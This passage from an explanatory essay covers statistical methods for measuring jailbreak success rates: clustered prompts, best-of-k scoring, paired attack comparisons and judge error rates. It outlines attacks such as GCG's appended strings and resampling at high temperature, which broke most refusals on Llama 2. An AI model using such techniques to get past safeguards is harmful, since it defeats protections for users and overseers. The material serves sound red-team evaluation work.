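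Neither the ordinary normal approximation nor the clustered version reached its stated coverage in small samples. The Wilson interval also fell short, since it assumes independent results. The paper plots the coverage without giving the values and doesn't state the number of clusters, so a team can't use the experiment to determine how many clusters are enough.

Only a hierarchical model had the right coverage at every sample size. It treats cluster success rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with θ. Bowyer and colleagues fit it by drawing 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, weighting each pair by the probability of the observed counts given that pair, and resampling the values of θ in proportion to the weights. The middle 95% of the resampled values form the interval.

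The hierarchical model's success is less surprising than it looks, because the simulation generated its data from the same model the method assumed. The method also did well under a different distribution of θ, but the clusters still varied according to a beta distribution. Real prompts might split into some that always work and many that never do. For a test with 1,000 prompts, averaging per prompt is easier and needs no such assumption. The hierarchical model is more useful with 10 or 20 clusters, where some assumption about their variation is unavoidable.

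Qiu found that resampling clusters also fails when there are few of them. In the mathematics test, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. In the programming test, it was 91% with eight repositories, 53% with two and zero with one, since a single repository leaves nothing to resample. Estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect worked better, with coverage between 93% and 98% for the concentrated samples in both tests. A team that regularly runs jailbreak tests could estimate ρ from its earlier results, provided the model and the kind of prompt are similar.

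### A fixed list or a wider population of requests

All the corrections above concern the wider population of requests from which the prompts came. A team may instead want to know the success rate on exactly these 1,000 prompts, for example because it reruns the same list after every change to a safeguard. The prompts are then not a sample of anything, and the only chance element is the variation between responses to the same prompt. The variance of the success rate becomes

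(v/n) × (1 − ρ),

because the differences between prompts no longer count as error. For 1,000 prompts with five tries each, a rate of 30% and a correlation of 0.5, the half-width is 0.9 points for the fixed list and 2.2 points for the wider population. The calculation that treats the 5,000 responses as independent gives 1.3 points, which is too wide for the fixed list and too narrow for the population.

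If a model always gives the same response to a prompt, one run through a fixed list of prompts gives the exact rate for that list, with no sampling error. This consistency does not reduce the uncertainty about other requests.

A limited pool of prompts is an intermediate case. If a team draws t clusters at random from a pool of T and wants the rate for the whole pool, it can multiply the part of the variance due to differences between clusters by 1 − t/T. This correction was large in Qiu's mathematics test because a sample of 100 templates used up much of the pool. Concentrating the problems on 10 templates multiplied the measured standard deviation by 3.52. The plain design effect predicted a factor of 2.77, and the corrected one predicted 3.49.

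Most published claims, such as the claim that one attack is more effective than another, are about the wider population of prompts, so their confidence intervals have to include the variation between prompts. No formula can correct for a prompt list that leaves out whole kinds of request.

### At least one success in k attempts

Many jailbreak studies use repeated attempts in another way and count a request as broken if any of them succeeds. A prompt with success probability pᵢ on a single try then has the probability

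1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

of at least one success in k independent tries. This is a different quantity from the average success rate per attempt, and much larger when k is large. A prompt that works on only 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't work with the average success rate across prompts. The invented cases below all have an average success rate of 10% per attempt.

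| How successes are spread over the prompts | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works on 10% of tries | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| Half work on 20% of tries, half never | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| One in ten always works, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Converting the 10% average directly would give 99% for 50 attempts in every row. That figure is correct only when all prompts are equally vulnerable, and otherwise it is too high.

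Chouldechova and colleagues observed this difference in Llama 2 13B Chat. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of many sampling settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% in most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success, while others became less likely to work. These changes largely cancelled out in the average success rate, but even a small chance per response often produces at least one success in 49 attempts.

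An interval for this quantity is straightforward if the team makes exactly k attempts on every prompt. Each prompt then yields one yes or no, and the Wilson interval applies with n equal to the number of prompts. For 1,000 prompts with five tries each, the best-of-five rate has a sample size of 1,000. If a team makes more attempts than k, it can use them all. With a attempts on a prompt and s successes, the standard estimate of the best-of-k probability is

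1 − C(a − s, k)/C(a, k),

which is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the a include at least one success. The team then averages these estimates over prompts.

Predicting results for more attempts than were made is much harder. A prompt that fails five times may never work, or it may work on 1% of tries and almost certainly succeed at least once in 392. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a hierarchical model for best-of-k rates and say they don't know how best to construct a corresponding interval with the normal approximation. The corrections for related prompts are also less dependable for these rates. When Qiu widened intervals for the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries, coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. One likely reason is that the estimated correlation ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on which questions Qiu used.

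### A best of 392 against a single response

In 2023, Huang and colleagues published an attack that varies the model's sampling settings and leaves the harmful request unchanged. They compared it with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

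Chouldechova and colleagues counted the responses behind each success rate. The new attack sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge graded only that response. GCG refined its string over 500 steps, but its rate is based on a single response per request, generated with the final string. The 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, whereas the 31% is a rate for single responses. More prompts would have narrowed both intervals without making the two rates comparable. They suggest that a fairer test would also have measured a best-of-392 rate for GCG, using 392 of the 500 strings from its search.

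They then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best method in the original comparison had reached 88%, plus or minus 4 points, with about 50 attempts per request. That comparison's baseline for the plain requests, 31% for this model, used only one response per request.

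The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The list also includes the questions about political activities, many of which are not clearly harmful. With 50 responses per request, a judge has 50 chances to record a false success. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how a current model would respond to 50 plain requests. Studies of newer models still need the baseline. A study that gives its attack k attempts should also give the unaltered request k attempts, with the same model, settings and judge.

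### Two attacks on the same prompts

When a team tries two attacks on the same prompts, the results are again correlated, but here the correlation helps the comparison. Some requests are easy for both attacks and some are hard for both. If each attack gets its own prompts, one may look better because it happened to get easier ones. On shared prompts, the difficulty of a request affects both results and largely cancels out of the difference between the success rates.

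An earlier example had attack A succeeding on 60 of 200 prompts and attack B on 80 of another 200, which gave a difference of 10 ± 9.3 percentage points. Suppose now that both attacks had used the same 200 prompts, with these invented results:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **A fails** | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| **Total** | 80 | 120 | 200 |

For each prompt, the team subtracts A's result from B's. The difference is 1 for the 30 prompts on which only B succeeded, −1 for the 10 on which only A did, and 0 for the other 160. The average difference is (30 − 10)/200 = 0.10, or 10 points as before. The variance of a single difference is the average of the squared differences minus the square of the average difference, which is 40/200 − 0.10² = 0.19. The standard error is √(0.19/200), or 3.1 points, and the interval is 10 ± 6.0 points.

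With separate prompts, the corresponding variance is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.45, so the team would need about 474 prompts per attack to match the precision of 200 shared ones. Detecting a difference of 10 points with 80% power requires 354 separate prompts per attack, or 708 responses. If the attacks agree as often as they do in the table, pairing reduces this to about 150 shared prompts, or 300 responses.

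Pairing narrows the interval only when the attacks tend to succeed on the same requests. If A's 60 successes and B's 80 had no prompts in common, the half-width would have been 11.5 points, wider than if each attack had been tested on a separate set of prompts. This could happen if, for example, one attack works mainly on requests for code and the other on requests for persuasive text.

In small samples, the paired normal approximation has the same weakness as the normal approximation for a single rate. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of results with mostly positive correlations, and every non-Bayesian method they tried had coverage that was too low with few prompts. They recommend a Bayesian model of the four counts in the table. They also consider a simpler Bayesian calculation that ignores the pairing acceptable, though its intervals are usually wider. With 200 prompts and 40 disagreements,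 the normal approximation should cause little error.

If the team tries each prompt several times with each attack, it averages each attack's results on each prompt, subtracts one attack's average from the other's, and treats the per-prompt differences as its sample. For a best-of-k comparison, it uses the same k for both attacks and subtracts one yes-or-no result from the other for each prompt. Both calculations require the results for individual prompts, so readers can't make a paired comparison from two published success rates.

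## How grader mistakes shift the measured rate

The intervals so far apply to the judged rate. A short formula gives the expected gap between that rate and the true rate θ.

### From the true rate to the judged rate

Judged successes come from two groups of responses. A share θ of all responses are true successes, and the judge marks a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity. The other 1 − θ are true failures, and the judge wrongly marks a fraction of these equal to its false positive rate, which is one minus the specificity. Adding the two groups gives the expected judged rate:

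judged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

In the invented running example, suppose the true success rate θ is 0.20 and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. Of the 2,000 responses, 400 are true successes, and the judge labels 360 of them correctly. It also labels 240 of the 1,600 failures as successes. The measured rate is therefore 600 out of 2,000, or 30%, and 40% of the judged successes are false.

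The Wilson interval of 0.280 to 0.320 is a sound interval for the judged rate, but it excludes the true rate of 0.20. With 200,000 responses, it would narrow to about 0.298 to 0.302 and still exclude the true rate.

Collecting the terms in θ turns the identity into a straight line:

judged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × θ,

where J is Youden's J, here 0.75. The line starts at the false positive rate, when no attack succeeds, and ends at the sensitivity, when every attack does. This judge would therefore give an average rate of 15% to a model that resisted everything, and 90% to a model that resisted nothing.

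The slope also shrinks differences between attacks. If two attacks truly succeed 30% and 40% of the time, their expected judged rates are 37.5% and 45%, so a gap of 10 points becomes 7.5. Detecting the smaller gap with 80% power takes about 673 separate prompts per attack, compared with 354 with a perfect judge. These figures assume that the judge has the same error rates on both attacks, which is often untrue.

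### When the judged rate is too high or too low

Subtracting θ from the judged rate gives the bias:

bias = (1 − specificity)(1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity)θ

The first term is the share of all responses that are false positives, and the second is the share that are missed successes. When θ is low, the judge has many failures to mark wrongly and few successes to miss, so the judged rate is too high. When θ is high, the opposite holds. As Lee and colleagues show, the two kinds of error cancel at

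θ = (1 − specificity)/(2 − specificity − sensitivity).

For the judge in the running example, this crossover is 0.15/0.25, or 0.60.

| True rate | Expected judged rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.75% | +13.75 points |
| 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| 95% | 86.25% | −8.75 points |

The crossover depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. A judge that made a tenth as many errors of each kind would have the same crossover and a tenth of the bias.

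At the crossover, the measured rate is right on average, but many individual verdicts are still wrong. With 2,000 responses and a true rate of 60%, the judge in the example misses 120 successes and marks 120 failures as successes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a judge can match the reference success rate and still disagree with the reference labels on individual responses.

A judge that makes more false negatives than false positives in one sample can still overstate the success rate in another where fewer attacks succeed. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) describes its attack success rates as conservative lower bounds because its judge missed more successes than it wrongly added. Two experts labelled 270 of its responses, and the judge missed 26 successes and wrongly marked 10 failures as successes. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate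 of 3.7%, but both are shares of all 270 responses. Together with the published precision of 94.4%, the counts imply about 195 true successes and 75 true failures, so each error rate is about 13%. When the two rates are equal, the errors cancel out if half of the attacks truly succeed. If these error rates hold throughout the study, its judged rates are too low only for attacks that succeed more than half the time, and too high for those that succeed less often.

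### Why false positives dominate when successes are rare

Suppose that an attack succeeds on 1% of prompts and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, better than in the running example on the second count. The expected judged rate is

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288,

nearly three times the true rate. In 10,000 responses, the judge finds 90 of the 100 successes and adds 198 false ones. Raising its sensitivity to 1 would make the judged rate slightly worse, at 2.98%. Raising its specificity to 0.998 would bring the judged rate down to 1.1%.

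Dividing the bias by θ shows why the two errors matter so unequally:

relative bias = (1 − specificity)/θ − (1 − J)

For a fixed false positive rate, the relative error from false positives grows without limit as the true rate θ approaches zero. Missed successes can lower the measured rate by at most 100%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, where they estimate the share of views on Pinterest that go to forbidden content. With a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.90, the measured rate is 90% too high. They therefore tune their grading prompts to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. A team measuring a low success rate should do the same, although a team searching for dangerous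 responses may reasonably prefer false alarms to misses.

Grader mistakes also affect claims about models that seem never to fail. If a model resists all 100 attacks, a judge with a 2% false positive rate still has an 87% chance of marking at least one success. Low sensitivity has the opposite effect, because the judge misses real successes. If the judge marks no successes in 100 attempts, the upper bound on the judged rate is about 3%, but if it detects only half of the true successes, the upper bound on the true rate θ is about 6%.

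*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of rare successes. The researchers ran GCG, the attack that appends a computed string of characters, on two Llama models with 520 requests each. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. Eight judges then graded the same responses. The table shows six of these judges, with error rates calculated from the published counts.

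| Judge | Judged rate | Missed successes | False positives | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 6.5% | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.3% | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 5.6% | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 67% | 1.6% |
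| GPT-4o, yes or no with stated criteria | 4.5% | 9 | 8 | 81% | 0.8% |

Llama Guard 3 found 45 of the 48 successes, but it also marked 2% of the failures as successes, which made its judged rate about a third too high. Misses can still outnumber false positives at a rate near 5% if the judge misses enough successes, as the HarmBench classifier does. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale grades 32 responses differently from the human labels but gives the same rate, because its misses and false positives cancel out.

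The success rate measured by OpenAI Moderation is only one point too high, but just 13 of the 58 responses it judged successful were real successes. It grades the response without the request, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

Raising the cutoff for success reduces false positives but increases false negatives. On the 1–5 scale, Wan and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more as a success. When they counted only a score of 5, the judged rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3%. These error rates are all measured against one person's labels under one written criterion, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point rather than the truth.

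### False positives over repeated attempts

False positives add up under best-of-k scoring, where one judged success is enough to count a request as broken. If every response to a request is truly a failure, and the judge marks each one wrongly with probability f, independently of the others, the probability that it counts the request as broken is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| False positive rate per response | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
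|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |

A judge with 98% specificity on single responses thus has only 36% specificity on requests with 50 attempts. The bias identity still applies, but with these new error rates. If 10% of requests truly broke within 50 attempts, the judged rate would be about 67%.

For a given average false positive rate, the worst case is a judge whose errors are independent across attempts. Suppose instead that the judge always errs on 2% of requests, perhaps because refusals of those requests contain words it treats as harmful, and never errs on the others. The share of requests it wrongly counts as broken then stays at 2% however many attempts the team makes. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, so the team can't calculate the best-of-k error from the single-response error alone. Nguyen and colleagues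 recommend checking the whole procedure, including any step that selects one response out of many for grading. Such a step favours responses that look like successes, which may include the ones most likely to mislead the judge.

Graders in studies that repeat attempts can have error rates well above 2%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 200 responses and found 81.1% precision, 76.0% sensitivity and 80.0% overall agreement. These percentages imply that the judge wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 responses that humans labeled negative, a false positive rate of about 16%. If errors were independent at that rate, 83% of requests with no real success in ten attempts would be wrongly marked as successes.

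Nguyen and colleagues found that judges can disagree widely when each request is tried many times. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, without any attack. With one response per request, all three judges counted no successes. With 100, the keyword rule counted a success on every request, the trained classifier on 80% and the prompted language model on 50%. An informal manual review put the figure at about 42%.

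Keyword rules handle incoherent text badly. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) reports a test, on human-labelled responses, of a rule that looks for refusal phrases at the start of a response. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request, and the rule marked all of these as successes.

A modest error rate per response could explain the jump from 0% to 100%. If the keyword rule wrongly counted 4% of responses as successful jailbreaks, it would have a 13% chance of counting none in 50 single responses, but a 98% chance of counting at least one in 100 tries at any given request.

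Repetition seems to have produced many real successes, since the rate rose from 0% to about 42% even under manual review. The review had no written criterion, however, and the gap between 42% and 50% is only about four requests. The review supports the view that the keyword rule greatly overstated the rate, but it can't show how accurate the prompted language model was.

### Error rates measured on jailbreak responses

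Early jailbreak studies often relied on judges with known weaknesses. In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 90 papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that matching refusal phrases was the second most common method, at 23.1%. A widely copied list of these phrases left out some, such as "not legal" and "not ethical", so some refusals counted as successes. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two benchmarks from 2024, each supplied a standard judge and a set of human-labelled responses. Davis and colleagues report that successes make up 45% of the HarmBench set and 21% of the StrongREJECT set.

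*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares HarmBench's own classifier with three small language models prompted to act as judges. It uses the HarmBench set of 596 responses, with the majority vote of three people as the reference label. Gao's figures imply 270 true successes, a true rate of 45.3%, and the false positive rates and judged rates below.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Judged rate |
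|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3.0% |

All four judges graded the same responses, so the spread from 3.0% to 52.9% comes entirely from the judges. Precision alone would be a poor basis for choosing a judge, because Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision but misses more than four out of five successes.

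Gao concludes that the classifier inflates the success rate by roughly its false positive rate. This approximation is good only when successes are rare. Here, only the 54.7% of responses that are failures can produce false positives, and a few missed successes offset some of them, so the measured rate is too high by 7.6 points rather than 16.

The identity also shows that a judge can be too strict on one set and too lenient on another. Phi-3.5-mini has a crossover of about 26%, which is why its judged rate is too low on this set. With the same error rates and a true rate of 5%, its expected judged rate would be about 15%. The HarmBench classifier has a crossover of about 86%, so it would overstate the success rate of all but the most successful attacks.

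The low sensitivities of the prompted judges do not show that language models are poor judges in general, because Gao used compressed models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters and did not tune the grading instructions. The classifier's results may not be typical either. Its sensitivity was 97% on HarmBench's own responses but 56% in the test by Wan and colleagues, where many of the successes it missed were answers to requests for misinformation.

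Without human labels, disagreement between judges gives some idea of how often they are wrong. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, an open-source tool that runs large sets of attacks automatically. The study graded the same responses from three models with Garak's own judges, most of which are fixed rules, and with a prompted language model. The two verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 kinds of attack, on more than half in six, and on 97% in one. If both judges are supposed to apply the same criterion, one of them must be wrong each time they disagree. For the kind of attack with 97% disagreement, at least one judge was therefore wrong on 48% or more of the responses, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

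## Why a sample must be graded by two methods

The bias of a judged rate depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A team cannot measure either from the judge's verdicts alone, and needs a more trusted method to grade some of the same responses.

### One equation with three unknowns

In the invented running example, the judge's tally over 2,000 responses gives a single number, the judged rate of 0.30. The identity that links this number to the true rate θ contains three unknowns:

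0.30 = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Very different combinations satisfy it.

| True rate θ | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any value | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.30 | any value |

The 600 judged successes fit every row equally well, and a larger test would not distinguish between them. Statisticians say such data do not identify θ.

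Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, make the same argument about medical tests. Their example has 15 positive results among 50 subjects, also a rate of 30%, which provides one piece of information for estimating three parameters. A Bayesian analysis can still produce an estimate because the priors supply the missing information, but the estimate then depends on those priors. An analyst who is sure the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 gets a true rate of 20%, while one who is sure the judge is perfect gets 30%. Lewis and Torgerson therefore insist that anyone who uses informative priors justify them with outside evidence.

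If the judge does better than chance, the expected judged rate must lie between the judge's false positive rate and its sensitivity, as Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors*. Apart from sampling error, a judged rate of 0.30 then implies a specificity of at least 0.70 and a sensitivity of at least 0.30, but the true rate could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

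### Two verdicts on the same response

Suppose the team asks people to grade 200 responses that the judge never sees, and they find 40 successes. This sample alone gives an estimate of 20% for θ, with a Wilson interval of 15% to 26%. But the estimate doesn't use the judge's 2,000 verdicts, and the team still can't tell how the judge errs.

Very different judges could report a 30% success rate when the true rate is 20%. Of 200 responses, a judge might mark all 40 true successes and 20 of the failures as successes, for a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.875. Or it might mark 12 of the true successes and 48 of the failures. Its sensitivity and false positive rate would then both be 0.30, so Youden's J would be zero.

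When both methods grade the same 200 responses, each response falls into one of four cells.

| | Reference label: success | Reference label: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: success** | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| **Judge: failure** | 4 | 136 | 140 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, write each cell's probability in terms of the three unknowns. A response is a true positive with probability θ × sensitivity and a false negative with probability θ × (1 − sensitivity). It is a false positive with probability (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) and a true negative with probability (1 − θ) × specificity. The four counts add up to 200, so three can vary freely, which is enough to estimate the three unknowns.

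The team can then also use the judge's verdicts on the other 1,800 responses (540 successes and 1,260 failures), because it knows how the judge's verdicts relate to the reference labels. Statisticians call this design double sampling. *Adjusting for Misclassification*, by Sang, Lopiano and colleagues, traces it to two papers Tenenbein published in 1970 and 1972.

The left column of the table gives a sensitivity of 36/40, or 0.90, with a Wilson interval of 0.77 to 0.96. The right column gives a specificity of 136/160, or 0.85, with an interval of 0.79 to 0.90. Sensitivity is less certain because it is estimated from only the 40 true successes among the 200 responses. The imbalance grows as attacks become less successful. At a true success rate of 5%, a sample of 200 would contain about 10 successes, and a judge that found 9 of them would have a sensitivity interval of 0.60 to 0.98.

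The top row gives a precision of 36/60, or 0.60, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.71.

### Agreement and kappa

Many papers report only how often the judge agrees with people. In the running example, the two verdicts match on 36 successes and 136 failures, so agreement is 172/200, or 0.86. A judge that never reported a success would match the reference labels on all 160 failures and score 0.80.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept its overall rate of successes but assigned them at random:

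κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The judge marks 30% of the dual-graded responses as successes and the reference method marks 20%, so chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.62. With raw agreement of 0.86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.63. Kappa is a better measure than raw agreement for the judge that never reports a success, because it gives that judge a score of zero rather than 0.80.

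Kappa still combines missed successes and false positives into one number, but the bias of the judged rate depends on the difference between their counts. Three judges that each make 28 errors on the same 200 responses show this.

| Missed successes | False positives | Agreement | Kappa | Judged rate (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 30% |
| 14 | 14 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 20% |
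| 28 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 6% |

The judge with the highest kappa overstates the success rate by half, while the judge in the second row has a lower kappa but no bias at this true rate. Kappa also changes with the true rate. If the running example's judge kept its sensitivity and specificity but graded an attack that succeeded 5% of the time, its kappa would fall from 0.63 to about 0.33.

Neither agreement nor kappa allows a team to correct the judged rate. Printing the four counts takes no more space and lets readers calculate both, along with everything else in this section.

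### Consistency and shared errors

Some teams run the same judge several times on each response and report how often its verdicts match. This measures consistency. A keyword rule gives the same verdict every time, even on responses it grades wrongly. Lewis and Torgerson draw a similar line between a test's analytical accuracy, which concerns its repeatability in the laboratory, and its diagnostic accuracy, its ability to tell diseased subjects from healthy ones. A test can have the first without the second. Repeated runs are worthwhile when the judge is a prompted language model whose verdicts vary by chance, because a majority vote removes some of that variation. But the vote keeps any error the judge makes on most runs.

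Agreement between two different judges is better evidence, provided that they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this assumption in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* on a related task, in which judges pick the better of two responses and their picks are checked against reference labels. They tested three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs, and each matched the labels 91% to 93% of the time. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

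The formula for the design effect also applies to judges. With an average error correlation ρ, k judges count as about k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, so these three were equivalent to about 1.4. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models, each with two grading prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so retraining a judge doesn't provide an independent second opinion. Pairs that combined a frontier model with an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07.

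The running example shows how shared errors inflate agreement. Two judges each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and each is wrong on 14% of responses. If their errors are independent given whether the attack succeeded, both are wrong on 2% of responses and they agree on 76%. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 9% and they agree on about 89%. Agreement is 13 points higher, although neither judge is more accurate.

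Hossain and colleagues did not test jailbreak responses, where correlations may be higher or lower. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when comparing prompted language models with decision models from two vendors. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Possible causes include similarities in the judges' training, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but the paper could not separate them.

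### Choosing the responses to grade twice

The running example uses the simplest design, a random draw of 200 responses from the 2,000. Its four cells have the same proportions as the whole test, apart from chance variation, so the team can read every rate directly from the table. But a random sample contains few successes when attacks rarely work. At a true success rate of 1%, 200 responses would contain about two successes.

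A team can guarantee more successes in its sample by taking a fixed number of items from each judge verdict, for example 100 judged successes and 100 judged failures. With the running example's judge, the first group would contain about 60 true successes and the second about 2.9. Calculating the rates directly from these counts would give a sensitivity of 60/62.9, or about 0.95, and a specificity of 97.1/137.1, or about 0.71. The correct values are 0.90 and 0.85. The estimates are wrong because judged successes make up half of the sample but only 30% of the test.

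Weighting corrects this by counting each of the 100 judged successes as 6 of the 600 in the test, and each of the 100 judged failures as 14 of the 1,400.

| Cell | Expected count in the sample | Weight | Estimated count in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 6 | 360 |
| False positives | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| False negatives | 2.9 | 14 | 40 |
| True negatives | 97.1 | 14 | 1,360 |

The weighted counts give a sensitivity of 360/400 and a specificity of 1,360/1,600, as they should.

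For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a ranking of frontier models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. They drew 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, balanced between judged successes and judged failures. The other 200 were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on which attacks had rarely worked. The judge's published error rates, 2.3% false positives and 23.6% missed successes, come from the raw counts.

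In the balanced part, the final labels confirmed all but 6 of 194 judged successes, but 58 of the 206 judged failures turned out to be successes. The raw sensitivity of about 76% would be right for these two models if the judge had marked about half of their responses as successes. If it had marked 20%, for example, judged failures would outnumber judged successes four to one, and the same error rates in each group would imply a sensitivity of only about 46%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their judge misses successes and that the real number of jailbreaks may be higher than they report, but weighting would show how much higher.

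### Verification bias

Checking only the judge's successes takes even less human grading, and it catches false alarms, the errors a team would be most embarrassed to publish. In the running example, human graders would confirm 60% of the judged successes, and the team would report a corrected rate of 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.18. The true rate is 0.20, because the judge also missed 40 successes among the 1,400 responses that nobody checked. This sample gives the judge's precision and a lower limit for the true rate, but not the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

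Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, and the standard treatment is a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses prostate cancer screening as its example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds some threshold, so they have little information about cancer in the rest. If researchers calculate accuracy only from the men who had a biopsy, sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. The unweighted sample of 100 and 100 erred in the same two directions because it also checked a larger share of the judged successes than of the judged failures.

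The mistake was once common. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias the researchers had not recognised.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction, proposed by Begg and Greenes, that works like the weights above. The method takes the proportion of diseased people among the verified patients with each test result and applies it to the unverified patients with the same result. This requires the verified patients to be typical of all patients with that result. A team violates this condition if it sends its annotators only the judged failures that look suspicious, and the weights will then overstate the number of missed successes.

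The correction also requires checking some of the negatives, and an American farm survey shows how many positives a first method can miss. Field staff for the US Department of Agriculture looked at pieces of land from a distance, marked each one as agricultural or not, and returned for interviews only at those marked agricultural. In a follow-up in 2009, staff also checked land that had been marked as not agricultural. Sang and colleagues report that the results raised the estimated number of farms by about 580,000, and that about 500,000 of these were on land marked as having no agricultural potential. Only about 6% of the places checked in that category were farms, but the category was very large.

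Even with verified negatives, the estimate of sensitivity depends on a few missed successes. In the sample of 100 and 100, the expected number of misses is 2.9, but chance could easily produce one or five. The weighted sensitivity would be 0.96 with one miss and 0.84 with five. The simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* showed that corrections perform poorly when there are few false negatives.

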